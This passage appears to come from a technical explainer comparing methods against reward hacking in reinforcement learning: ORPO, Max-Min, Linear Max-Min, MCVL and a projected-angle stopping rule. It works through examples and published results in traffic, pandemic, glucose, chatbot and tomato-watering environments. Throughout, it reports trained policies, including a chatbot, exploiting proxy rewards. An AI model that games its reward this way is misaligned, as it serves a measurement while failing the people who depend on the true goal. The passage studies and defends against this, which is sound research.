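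$$D\left(\cos\varphi\cos\psi-\sin\varphi\sin\psi\right)=D\cos(\varphi+\psi)$$

The true gain is D times the cosine of the angle between the change in behaviour and the true reward. If an engineer knows only that the change in behaviour is at an angle ψ to the proxy and the true reward is at an angle φ to it, the angle between them could be as large as φ + ψ, so the worst-case gain is D cos(φ + ψ). In the invented highway example, φ is 36.7°. Smoother merging has ψ = 12.8°, so the largest possible angle is 49.5° and the worst-case gain is positive. Ramp blocking has ψ = 78.3°, so the largest possible angle is 115° and the worst-case gain is negative.

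It follows that Max-Min and ORPO guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies. The Max-Min objective is positive when φ + ψ is less than 90°. This is equivalent to cos ψ > sin φ, or

$$m>\sqrt{1-r^2}\;D$$

which is also the condition for Laidlaw and colleagues' bound to be positive. When the condition fails, some reward with the assumed correlation gives the policy no gain at all, so no test that uses only r, m and D could approve more policies. In the roadworks example, φ and ψ are both 60°, and Max-Min stays at the reference policy just as ORPO does.

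The methods differ in the size of the guarantee. The Max-Min figure exceeds ORPO's by

$$D\tan\varphi\,\left(1-\sin(\varphi+\psi)\right)$$

For any r below 1 and any change in behaviour, this gap is zero only when φ + ψ = 90°, where both guarantees are zero. ORPO's bound is therefore exact at the boundary between approved and rejected policies and too low everywhere else. Because the gap varies between policies, the two methods can rank the approved policies differently.

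The parameter r determines whether a policy should move away from the reference and in which direction, but not how far. Suppose an operator uses the new policy in a randomly chosen fraction t of runs and the reference policy in the rest. The change in occupancy shrinks by the factor t, and so do m and D. The angle ψ stays the same, so the objective becomes tD cos(φ + ψ). This is largest at t = 1 if it is positive and at t = 0 if it is negative, and no intermediate value of t is better than both. A policy that should move therefore goes as far in the chosen direction as the environment permits.

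ORPO has the same property, because its penalty is also proportional to D. If the penalty were proportional to D² instead, the objective tm − λt²D² would be highest at t = m/(2λD²), so doubling λ would halve the step. Lowering r in Max-Min turns the change in behaviour towards the proxy's own direction, ψ = 0, in which every pair's share of time changes in proportion to its standardised proxy reward. An engineer used to D² penalties might instead expect a lower r to keep the program closer to its reference policy.

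Moving in this direction can make a bad outcome more common. Suppose the program on the invented highway can freely choose how much time traffic spends in each situation. For every r below 1, the Max-Min optimum is then 98% free-flowing traffic and 2% blocked ramps, twice as much blocking as under human drivers. Average speed gives these two situations the same reward, so the proxy and the correlation can't be used to tell which is better, and the method doubles both as a hedge. Its true return is 0.86, far above the reference policy's −0.07 but below the 1 it could have reached by avoiding blocked ramps altogether.

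### An example with three answers

An example with one question and three answers shows what happens as the assumed correlation changes. Answer b is the good one. Answer c is worthless but has the highest proxy reward.

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |

Under the reference policy, the proxy has mean 0.6 and variance 0.44, and the true reward has mean 0.4 and variance 0.24. The average of their product is 0.4, so their covariance is 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.16. The actual correlation is 0.16 divided by the square root of 0.44 × 0.24, which is 0.49.

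The next table gives the Max-Min objective for three policies at four assumed values of r. The mixed policy gives answer b two thirds of the time and c one third of the time, and never gives a.

| Policy | True return | r = 0.3 | r = 0.49 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always b | 1 | −0.84 | −0.63 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| Always c | 0 | −1.40 | −0.82 | 0.41 | 1.34 |
| Mixed | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.05 |

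The mixed policy moves exactly in the proxy's direction. It changes the probabilities of a, b and c by −100%, +67% and +233%, and each change is 5/3 times the difference between that answer's proxy reward and the average of 0.6. So m = D = 1.11, the penalty is zero, and every reward in the uncertainty set gives the policy the same return. At the actual correlation, its guaranteed gain is 0.54 standard deviations of the true reward, or 0.27. This equals its actual gain, since its true return is 0.67 and the reference policy's is 0.40.

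The policy cannot move any further in this direction, because the probability of answer a has already reached zero. It can only exchange b for c, which raises the proxy return but also gives the adversary something to exploit. Always answering c has m = 2.11 and $\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$ = 2.13, so it overtakes the mixed policy when

$$2.11\,r-2.13\sqrt{1-r^2}\;>\;1.11\,r$$

This happens once r exceeds 3/√11, or about 0.905. For any assumed r above 0 and up to that value, the mixed policy is optimal and has a true return of 0.67. For any higher r, the optimum is c, which is reward hacking because its true return of 0 is below the reference policy's 0.40.

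In this example, understating the correlation does no harm, and neither does overstating it by 0.4. But an engineer who tried 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and saw identical results might conclude that r doesn't matter, although 0.91 would ruin the policy. With more than three answers, the policy may change gradually once r passes the threshold. As long as a policy can move exactly in the proxy's direction, however, the optimum stays the same over some range of small r.

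ORPO's policy changes more smoothly over the same values of r. At its optimum, it answers c with probability 34% for r = 0.3, 36% for 0.49 and 49% for 0.8, and otherwise answers b. The true return falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and then to 0.51. From about 0.892 upwards, ORPO also always answers c. Its policy does slightly worse than the mixed one at moderate values of r, but the decline in true return would warn an engineer who could measure some true rewards.

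Neither method ever finds the best policy, which is always to answer b, because the proxy prefers c.

### Training against a moving adversary

The adversary's reward Z* has a value for each state-action pair, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it. Differentiating the Max-Min objective with respect to the new policy's occupancy gives Z* plus a constant, so a small improvement in return under Z* also slightly improves the worst-case return. Apart from the new objective, the training rounds are much like ORPO's, and a discriminator again estimates L.

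The updates have to be small because the adversary picks the worst reward again after each one. If the policy on the invented highway makes merging smoother, the worst reward is the one that favours blocked ramps. A program that fully optimised that reward would start blocking ramps, the adversary would switch to the reward that penalises blocking, and the program would switch back. Small steps let the policy settle between these two behaviours.

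Squaring a noisy estimate of m gives a value for m² that is too high on average. If m is 0.1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the average squared estimate is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, five times the correct value. This error would make D² − m² too small and weaken the penalty. Liu and colleagues avoid it by estimating m from two independent batches of runs and multiplying the two estimates.

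They also prove that the average error in L shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/4}$, where n is the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. A second proof shows that training approaches a policy that small changes cannot improve, though it may not be the best policy overall. The proofs exclude the situations in which the method has the least information, because the first assumes that L stays between two positive limits, and the second also assumes that the reference policy's occupancy never falls below some minimum.

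### State-action pairs the reference policy never visits

The three conditions on the uncertainty set (mean, variance and correlation) are averages over the reference policy's behaviour, so a pair that this policy never visits does not affect them. The adversary can therefore give such a pair any reward, and a policy that visits it, however rarely, has an unlimited worst-case loss. The variance condition still limits the loss from pairs that the reference policy visits only rarely.

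In theory, this keeps the program out of unvisited pairs, because L and D are infinite for any policy that enters them. But a discriminator trained on a finite number of examples may give a moderate value where the correct one is infinite. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained with ORPO still entered unvisited regions, and they attribute this to too little training of the discriminator.

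An infinite loss is also useless for comparing policies, since it makes every policy with an unvisited pair equally bad. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate the worst-case return over visited pairs only and report the time spent in unvisited pairs separately. In environments with continuous states, they count a pair as unvisited if the discriminator's output diverges. This never happened in two of their simulators, but they caution that the discriminator may have been unable to recognise rare events.

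To combine the two figures, they propose a lowest feasible reward, $R_{\min}$, for every unvisited pair. The comparison then depends on how low that reward is. In a small grid world where a program waters tomato plants, their Max-Min policy had a worst-case return of −1.37 over visited pairs and spent about 0.0010% of its time in unvisited ones. A version of ORPO with a more thoroughly trained discriminator had −1.09 and 0.0031%. Liu and colleagues regard the smaller share as a sign of greater robustness. But setting the two totals equal,

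$$-1.37+0.0000101\,R_{\min}=-1.09+0.0000309\,R_{\min}$$

gives $R_{\min}$ ≈ −13,500. Max-Min therefore has the better total only if an unvisited situation could be more than about 13,500 standard deviations worse than the reference policy's average. Whether a reward that low is plausible depends on the application, and the correlation provides no help in deciding.

### Narrowing the set with known features

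Many rewards in the uncertainty set are implausible. No traffic engineer wants blocked ramps, yet the guarantee for smoother merging had to cover that possibility. Liu and colleagues' second method, Linear Max-Min, reduces such over-conservatism by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

$$R(s,a)=\theta_1\phi_1(s,a)+\theta_2\phi_2(s,a)+\cdots+\theta_k\phi_k(s,a),\qquad \theta_j\ge 0$$

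Each feature φ_j is something an engineer can measure, such as a car's speed or its distance from the car in front. The weights θ_j are unknown. The adversary must still satisfy the conditions on mean, variance and correlation, but it can now choose only the weights.

On the invented highway, one feature is average speed and the other is −1 when the ramp is blocked and 0 otherwise. The true reward is the first feature plus 7 times the second. The reward that favours blocked ramps would need a negative weight on the second feature, so the new assumption excludes it and leaves only the true reward. The guaranteed gain for smoother merging rises from 0.53 to its actual value of 0.75. The program also no longer has any reason to hedge, and if it could divide its time freely, it would avoid blocked ramps completely.

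Features also help limit the reward at unvisited pairs. If human drivers never blocked the ramp for an hour, the original method would place no limit on the reward for doing so. In the linear version, the drivers' observed behaviour limits the weights, and the same weights apply to the hour-long blockage, so its worst-case reward is finite as long as its feature values are finite. This works only if the reference policy's behaviour varies enough to separate the features. If a feature never varied under human driving, the variance condition could not limit its weight.

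The linear problem has no simple formula for the worst weights in general. Liu and colleagues therefore first replace the features with combinations of them that are uncorrelated under the reference policy and have equal variance, a step known as whitening. In terms of the new features, the worst weights are

$$\theta_j^*=\max\left(0,\;\frac{q_j}{2\lambda_3}\right)$$

where q_j is the new policy's average of feature j minus two adjustments that enforce the conditions on correlation and mean, and λ₃ is a negative number that enforces the condition on variance. (The main text of the paper prints the fraction with the opposite sign, while a later derivation in its appendix has this form.) The weight is positive only when q_j is negative, so the adversary emphasises the features that the policy neglects and gives the others a weight of zero. A computer finds λ₃ and the two adjustments numerically.

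An engineer can interpret the resulting weights directly. If the worst-case reward puts nearly all its weight on the distance between cars, the policy is most vulnerable to an error in that part of the proxy. The original method's worst-case reward is a separate number for each state-action pair, which is much harder to interpret.

Two details of the derivation weaken the claim that the weights are non-negative combinations of the original features with no other restriction. First, the sum has no constant term, so requiring its mean to be zero adds no restriction only if the engineer first subtracts each feature's average under the reference policy. Second, Liu and colleagues apply the sign restriction after whitening, which mixes the features. For two standardised features with a correlation of 0.6, a weight of 1 on the first whitened feature and 0 on the second corresponds to weights of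 1.19 and −0.40 on the original features. The set can therefore include rewards that penalise something every designer wants.

The calculation also needs memory proportional to the square of the number of features, and computing time proportional to the cube. Liu and colleagues warn that the usual remedy, discarding directions in which the features vary little, could badly distort the worst reward because whitening magnifies those directions.

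Choosing the features requires a judgement about the true reward. In the traffic simulator, the proxy combines speed, acceleration and the distance to the car in front, while the true reward uses commute time instead of speed. An engineer who supplies only the proxy's features leaves out commute time, the feature that matters most. Unless commute time is a weighted sum of the supplied features, the true reward is then outside the set, and the stronger guarantee does not apply to it. The original set would still contain the true reward as long as r was correct.

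## How results change with the assumed correlation

In the example with three answers, Max-Min chose the same policy for most values of r and then failed abruptly just above 0.9. Laidlaw et al. and Liu et al. varied their conservatism parameters in five larger environments, where training is noisy and nobody can calculate the best policy. Both groups kept a true reward for evaluation, so they could measure how well each setting worked.

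| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes | Average speed | Imitates the human-driver model |
| Pandemic: the program sets lockdown levels | Includes political cost | Leaves out political cost | Imitates real and hand-written government strategies |
| Glucose: the program doses insulin | Patient's health risk | Emphasises the cost of insulin | Imitates a standard automatic controller |
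| Chatbot | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from a reward model with 70 million parameters | Language model fine-tuned on example responses |
| Tomato: a robot waters plants | Number of watered plants | Adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

### ORPO at its best setting

Laidlaw and colleagues trained five policies from different random seeds for each penalty weight. The next table gives median true returns. The ORPO column uses the weight with the highest true return, which an engineer could not have identified without access to the true reward.

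| Environment | Reference | Proxy without penalty | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in all five environments. ORPO beat the reference policy in all five. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator, or 16% with a penalty that compares the states visited but not the actions. In the tomato environment, ORPO did better than training on the true reward, so the last column is not a strict upper limit. That column has no entry for the chatbot because the researchers found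 that enough optimisation could exploit the larger reward model as well.

For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to compare the trained policies' responses with the reference policy's. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of the comparisons. With the usual KL penalty, the range was wider, from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. The median win rates were close, at 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL, so the main advantage of chi-squared here was consistency.

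### Correlations implied by the penalty weights

Since ORPO's weight is λ = σ√(1 − r²), with σ for the proxy's standard deviation, each weight corresponds to an assumed correlation:

$$r=\sqrt{1-(\lambda/\sigma)^2}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues searched over weights rather than correlations, but they published σ for four environments, so the weights in those environments can be converted to correlations. The table gives the median true return for each weight.

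| λ/σ | Implied r | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomato |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.9987 | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | −58.21 | −11.17 | −127.0 | 0.60 |
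| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −27.16 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| *Reference* | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

The best weight corresponds to a correlation of 0.98 in three of the environments and 0.9998 in the pandemic simulator. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the two rewards for each reference policy and found a positive correlation every time, but the figures above are inferred from the weights and may exceed the actual correlations. The penalty in their theorem guards against the most harmful errors that a correlation permits, so if the actual errors are less harmful, a lighter penalty works better and the implied correlation is higher than the actual one.

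The pandemic simulator allows a rough comparison between the implied correlation and the actual one. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference policy has the same average return, −12.01, under the proxy and the true reward, and their normalised results imply that the two rewards also have the same standard deviation. The rewards differ only in political cost, so the reference policy probably almost never incurs it. If so, the actual correlation is close to 1, and an implied value of 0.9998 is reasonable.

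When r is close to 1, small differences in it have large effects. In the traffic simulator, raising r from 0.995 to 0.9987 lowers the median true return from −1.35 to −54.35 thousand. Even at 0.995, the standard deviation over the five runs was 30 thousand, so at least one run had already failed while the median still looked good.

The top row for glucose is harder to explain. At r = 0, the objective is the normalised proxy gain m minus D. Since m never exceeds D, no policy can score above zero, which is the reference policy's score. If the correlation is positive, any policy that scores zero has a true return at least as high as the reference policy's. Yet the trained policies had a median true return of −113.3 thousand, well below the reference policy's.

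The conversion does not apply to the chatbot, where the researchers made the penalty proportional to D² instead of D. For the chatbot, five of the nine chi-squared weights they tried beat the reference policy, compared with two of the nine KL weights.

### Max-Min from 0.1 to 0.9

Liu and colleagues trained Max-Min policies at nine values of r, again with five seeds each, and published the full results for four environments. Their reference policies have different returns from those of Laidlaw and colleagues (−1,004 instead of −2,280 in traffic, for example), so the two papers' numbers are not directly comparable. The table gives mean true returns, in bold where Max-Min beat the reference.

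| r | Traffic | Tomato | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | 0.13 | −18.48 | −169.3 |
| 0.2 | −1,313 | **7.79** | −16.31 | −150.2 |
| 0.3 | **−750** | **7.68** | −19.27 | −118.3 |
| 0.4 | **−733** | **8.24** | −19.21 | −113.5 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | **7.38** | −13.75 | −125.1 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | **6.65** | −13.15 | −95.9 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | 0.16 | **−11.01** | **−51.7** |
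| 0.8 | −1,359 | 1.02 | **−11.20** | **−33.3** |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | 0.37 | **−11.05** | **−48.2** |
| *Reference* | −1,004 | 5.96 | −12.01 | −79.7 |

Max-Min beat the reference policy in 13 of the 36 settings: two in traffic, five in tomato, and three each in pandemic and glucose. No single value of r succeeded in more than two environments. Values of 0.3 and 0.4 worked in traffic and tomato but produced reward hacking in pandemic and glucose, while values of 0.7 and above worked in pandemic and glucose but produced reward hacking in traffic and tomato. The settings that worked in traffic did worse than the reference policy when used in glucose.

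### Why ORPO's weight barely moves over the same range

For comparison, Liu and colleagues converted the same nine correlations into ORPO weights. In the tomato environment, these weights run only from 0.050 down to 0.021, because √(1 − r²) falls from just 0.995 to 0.436 as r rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Laidlaw and colleagues swept a hundredfold range of weights and got their best results at λ/σ = 0.2 or below. Those values require a correlation above 0.9, so an evenly spaced grid from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves out ORPO's most useful settings. Liu and colleagues therefore say that ORPO needs a search over a broader range of weights.

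Even on this unfavourable grid, ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 settings: seven in traffic, six in glucose, two in pandemic and none in tomato. Max-Min did so in 13, although ORPO's successes are more scattered. In traffic, ORPO's true return was −689 at r = 0.3, −1,109 at 0.4 and −673 at 0.5, while the weight changed by only about 5% at each step. The published error margins for these returns are between 1 and 2. Such a small change in weight is unlikely to have moved the return by more than 400 and back again, so the variation between training runs must be much larger than those margins. Isolated successes and failures in the Max-Min table may also be due to this variation.

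The tomato results are also inconsistent with the earlier paper, in which Laidlaw and colleagues reported true returns of 7.99 and 8.61 at weights of 0.050 and 0.025. Liu and colleagues report less than 1 for all nine weights between 0.050 and 0.021. The weight alone cannot account for that difference, so this part of Liu and colleagues' sweep provides little evidence about how ORPO depends on r.

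### The price of robustness

Liu and colleagues also compared one selected policy per method. They chose r for Max-Min by estimated worst-case return. For ORPO, they followed the original practice of choosing the weight by true return, which gives ORPO an advantage. Worst-case returns are measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average and exclude state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits.

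| Environment | True return: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst-case return: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

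Max-Min has the better worst-case return in every environment, but ORPO has the higher true return in traffic, chatbot and tomato. In those three, Max-Min's improvement over the reference policy was 25%, 35% and 27% smaller than ORPO's. This is the return lost to robustness if the true reward is the one the researchers used. The two methods were nearly equal in glucose. In pandemic, ORPO fell below the reference policy, but a better choice of weight would have avoided this, since the researchers' sweep included an ORPO weight with a true return of −11.45.

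Linear Max-Min, which assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, reduced the loss that came with robustness. In traffic it reached −675, almost as high as ORPO, and in pandemic it had the best true return of any method, −9.90. For the chatbot, an ensemble of several reward models, meant to make the proxy more reliable, had the highest proxy return but a true return of only 16.12.

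The largest worst-case figures do not deserve much confidence. For ORPO to have a worst-case return of −5.3 million in the pandemic simulator, D would have to be above 7 million, which means that the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the reference policy's averages more than 50 trillion under the new policy. The pandemic runs of Laidlaw and colleagues collected about a million records, too few to establish that the reference policy visits a situation less than once in a trillion steps. Such a figure is therefore an extrapolation by the discriminator, the network that estimates the ratio. It suggests that the new policy often enters situations that are rare under the reference policy, but it is not reliable evidence of how rare they are.

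### How much comes from training the discriminator

Max-Min has a different objective from the original ORPO, and Liu and colleagues also trained its discriminator for longer in each round. To separate the effects of these two changes, they ran ORPO*, which keeps ORPO's objective but uses the longer discriminator training.

| Environment | True return: ORPO | ORPO* | Worst-case return: ORPO | ORPO* | Max-Min |
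|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −666 | −799 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.84 | −11.06 | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (true returns in thousands) | −49.7 | −48.3 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | 9.10 | 7.96 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

Longer training improved the worst-case return in every environment. It also halved the time spent in unvisited pairs in traffic and cut it by almost 90% in tomato. In glucose, longer training accounts for nearly three quarters of the difference in worst-case return between ORPO and Max-Min, and in tomato, ORPO* had a higher worst-case return than Max-Min. Most of the difference remains in traffic and pandemic, so the new objective seems to matter more there.

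In pandemic and glucose, ORPO*'s true return is within 0.1 of Max-Min's, which suggests that the better discriminator produced nearly all of Max-Min's advantage over ORPO. In traffic and tomato, the better discriminator lowered ORPO's true return. A more accurate estimate of the distance makes the penalty more reliable, but the penalty then also applies to harmless departures that a less accurate estimate would have missed.

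Laidlaw and colleagues also tried updating the policy before the discriminator instead of after it. In the pandemic simulator, this lowered the median true return from −10.68 to −11.51 and more than doubled the spread between runs. Results in the other environments changed little.

### Why small values of r failed

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at small r to over-conservatism. They say that preparing for extreme forms of reward hacking hurts the program's general performance.

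An over-conservative policy should stay close to the reference policy. ORPO's results with heavy penalties in the pandemic simulator are consistent with this. At implied correlations from 0 to 0.98, its true return stayed within 0.1 of the reference policy's, and it missed the improvement available with lighter penalties. But Max-Min at r = 0.1 fell far below the reference in all four environments. In the tomato environment, it also spent over 100 times as much time as at r = 0.4 in state-action pairs the reference policy never visits, which a cautious policy should avoid.

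The worst-case returns rule out this explanation more firmly. The reference policy's worst-case return is zero for every r, so successful optimisation would reach at least zero. But all 36 Max-Min policies in the sweeps have negative worst-case returns, as do all five selected policies, which makes them worse than the untrained reference policy by the method's own criterion.

The clearest example is the pandemic simulator, where reward hacking occurred at six of the nine settings. If the actual correlation there is close to 1, none of the settings overstated it, so exact optimisation could not have produced reward hacking at any of them.

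Something therefore went wrong in the optimisation or in the estimates that guided it. Another set of results from Liu and colleagues supports this conclusion. They took the tomato policies trained at four values of r and calculated each policy's worst-case return at all four.

| r in training | Evaluated at 0.1 | At 0.4 | At 0.7 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.34 | −1.12 | −0.74 | −0.27 |
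| 0.4 | −1.66 | −1.37 | −0.70 | −0.05 |
| 0.7 | −2.10 | −1.82 | −1.33 | −0.66 |
| 0.9 | −9.10 | −8.92 | −7.60 | −5.49 |

If optimisation had succeeded, the policy trained for each r would have the highest worst-case return in the column for that r. This is true only for 0.1. The policy trained for 0.9 has by far the lowest worst-case return at 0.9, which its training was supposed to maximise. In traffic, its worst-case return at that value is −9,330, compared with −22 for the policy trained for 0.3. Liu and colleagues attribute the failures at high r to trusting the proxy too much. That may have contributed to the low true returns, but it cannot explain a low score on an objective that assumes the same r.

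The estimates are also inconsistent with each other. For a fixed policy, the worst-case return at correlation r is $r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$, so its values at two correlations determine m and D, and therefore its value at any other. For the traffic policy trained for r = 0.3, the reported values of −2,795 at r = 0.1 and −268 at r = 0.3 imply about +2,445 at r = 0.5, but the reported value is −82. Averaging over several runs can't explain the mismatch, because the averages of m and $\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$ would obey the same formula. For the tomato policy trained for r = 0.4, the same calculation predicts −0.87 at r = 0.7 and −0.28 at r = 0.9, which are much closer to the reported values of −0.70 and −0.05.

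Errors of this kind probably do the most damage when r is small. When r is 0.1, the objective weights the penalty 9.95 times as heavily as the proxy return, so an error of 0.1 in $\sqrt{D^2-m^2}$ changes the objective about as much as one standard deviation of proxy return. The solution may then depend more on errors in the penalty than on either reward.

When the adversary could use only the features in the proxy, Linear Max-Min was the only method whose selected policies had worst-case returns above zero, at 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in pandemic. When the adversary could use the true reward's features, including one missing in training, these returns fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

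### When no penalty weight can work

Even with perfect optimisation, there may be no good setting to find. Consider a safe policy, the best policy for the true reward, and a policy that exploits the proxy. Measure each proxy gain m and each distance d from the safe policy. A penalty weight w ranks the best policy above the other two if

$$\frac{m_{\text{hack}}-m_{\text{best}}}{d_{\text{hack}}-d_{\text{best}}}\;<\;w\;<\;\frac{m_{\text{best}}}{d_{\text{best}}}$$

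where the hacking policy is the more distant one. The lower limit makes hacking unattractive, and the upper limit keeps the improvement worthwhile. Rearranging shows that such a weight exists only if the best policy gains more proxy reward per unit of distance than the hacking policy does.

In the example with three answers, always giving answer b is best and always giving answer c is reward hacking. The table shows each policy's proxy gain per unit of distance under three distance measures.

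| Distance | Always b | Always c | Does a suitable weight exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.49 | 0.70 | No |
| KL | 0.66 | 0.92 | No |
| D² | 0.40 | 0.23 | Yes, between 0.20 and 0.40 |

A penalty on D or KL that is heavy enough to reject c also rejects b. A penalty on D² can reject c without rejecting b because it grows faster with distance. But it is only shown to rank these three policies correctly, and a mixture of answers could still score higher than b.

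Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, argue that staying near a safe reference creates this conflict between preventing hacking and allowing improvement. Their method, MCVL, checks each new transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) before the program learns from it, and does not penalise distance from a reference. If the reward differs noticeably from what the program's current reward model predicts, MCVL trains two copies of the program for the same number of steps, one with the new transition and one without. It then estimates both copies' future returns using the current reward model and value estimates, and discards the transition if including it lowers the estimated return.

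In one gridworld used to test MCVL, the program should push a box upwards, but pressing a certain cell gives a false reward of 5. Pressing that cell repeatedly earns the most proxy reward but moves the box down. MCVL rejected transitions that led to this behaviour. In a second version, where the program can collect the 5 and still push the box up, MCVL accepted every transition and matched a program trained on the true reward. It therefore did not reject the reward simply for being unfamiliar.

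Opryshko and colleagues ran ten seeds in each of four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks. They compared MCVL with an ordinary learner, a program trained on the true reward, and a policy frozen after its initial safe training. The ordinary learners exploited the proxies, while MCVL's final true returns were comparable to those of the program trained on the true reward in all seven environments. In the robot tasks the frozen policy did substantially worse, so stopping after the safe training would have lost much of the available improvement.

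MCVL still assumes that it has initial data without reward hacking, from which it learns what normal rewards look like. For the robot tasks, random behaviour provided suitable data because it rarely triggered the false rewards. The gridworlds needed separate versions with the opportunity for hacking removed, which requires knowing about that opportunity in advance. The main experiments also used the environments' true dynamics to evaluate the two copies, and every check adds two rounds of training and simulation.

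MCVL's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimated returns. If every estimate is within ε of the true return, MCVL rejects any transition whose inclusion would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that nothing ensures that ε is small. If the estimates already favour a form of hacking, a transition that encourages more of it will pass the test.

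## Limits set by an angle between rewards or by a quantile

Two other methods limit optimisation without a penalty on distance. Karwowski and colleagues stop training at a point that depends on θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* imitates the reference policy but keeps only the fraction q of its actions with the highest proxy reward. Like r, θ and q reflect how much the designer trusts the proxy, but they rest on different assumptions about where it can be wrong.

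### The projected angle

An occupancy measure is a list of numbers, one for each state-action pair, so each policy corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per pair. With finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to policies that always choose the same action in a given state. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return increases as its point moves in that direction.

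With |S| states and |A| actions, the polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, fewer than the |S||A| of the space around it, because a policy cannot spend time in a state without entering it. The part of a reward that is perpendicular to the polytope adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it does not affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues remove this part from both rewards. The *projected angle* is the angle between the two remaining vectors, and it is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

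The example with three answers shows the calculation if answer c now has a true reward of 0.5 instead of 0.

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward | Projected proxy | Projected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

With a single question, the only restriction on the occupancies is that they sum to 1, so projecting a reward means subtracting its average. The dot product of the two projected rewards is 0.5. Their lengths are √2 and √0.5, which multiply to 1, so the cosine is 0.5 and the angle between them is 60°.

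### Why the true return rises and then falls

Here the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the policies that always give a, b or c. Suppose training starts at the centre, where each answer has a probability of 1/3, and follows *steepest ascent*, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return most per unit of distance.

The program first shifts probability from a to c. When the probability of a reaches zero, b has a probability of 1/3 and c of 2/3, and the true return has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. For any projected angle below 90°, a path that starts inside the polytope begins with a rise in true return. But the program has reached an edge of the triangle, where it can raise the proxy return only by replacing b with c. If it continues until it always answers c, the true return falls back to 0.50.

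A larger problem has many more faces, and the path can change direction at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy return never rises faster per unit of distance after a turn than before it. The path therefore turns further and further from the proxy's direction, and a fall in true return becomes more likely as training continues. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes this fall less likely. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow a roughly similar path.

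### When to stop

If the projected angle is at most θ, the true reward lies in a cone around the proxy's direction, and this cone is the uncertainty set. Theorem 1 of Karwowski and colleagues determines when a change from policy A to policy B is risky. Some reward in the cone gives B a lower return than A exactly when

$$\frac{J(\pi_B,\tilde{R})-J(\pi_A,\tilde{R})}{\lVert\mu_B-\mu_A\rVert}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\lVert M\tilde{R}\rVert$$

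where $M\tilde{R}$ is the projected proxy and the double bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. Dividing the left side by $\lVert M\tilde{R}\rVert$ gives the cosine of the angle ψ between the change and the proxy. As with ORPO and Max-Min, where r was the cosine of the angle, the true return can fall once θ + ψ exceeds 90°.

The stopping rule applies this test throughout training:

1. Choose θ, an upper limit on the projected angle.
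2. Find the next policy on the training path.
3. Divide its gain in proxy return by the distance between its occupancy measure and the current policy's.
4. If the result is below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy, keep the current policy and stop. Otherwise, move to the next policy and return to step 2.

(The paper's pseudocode prints this inequality the wrong way round.)

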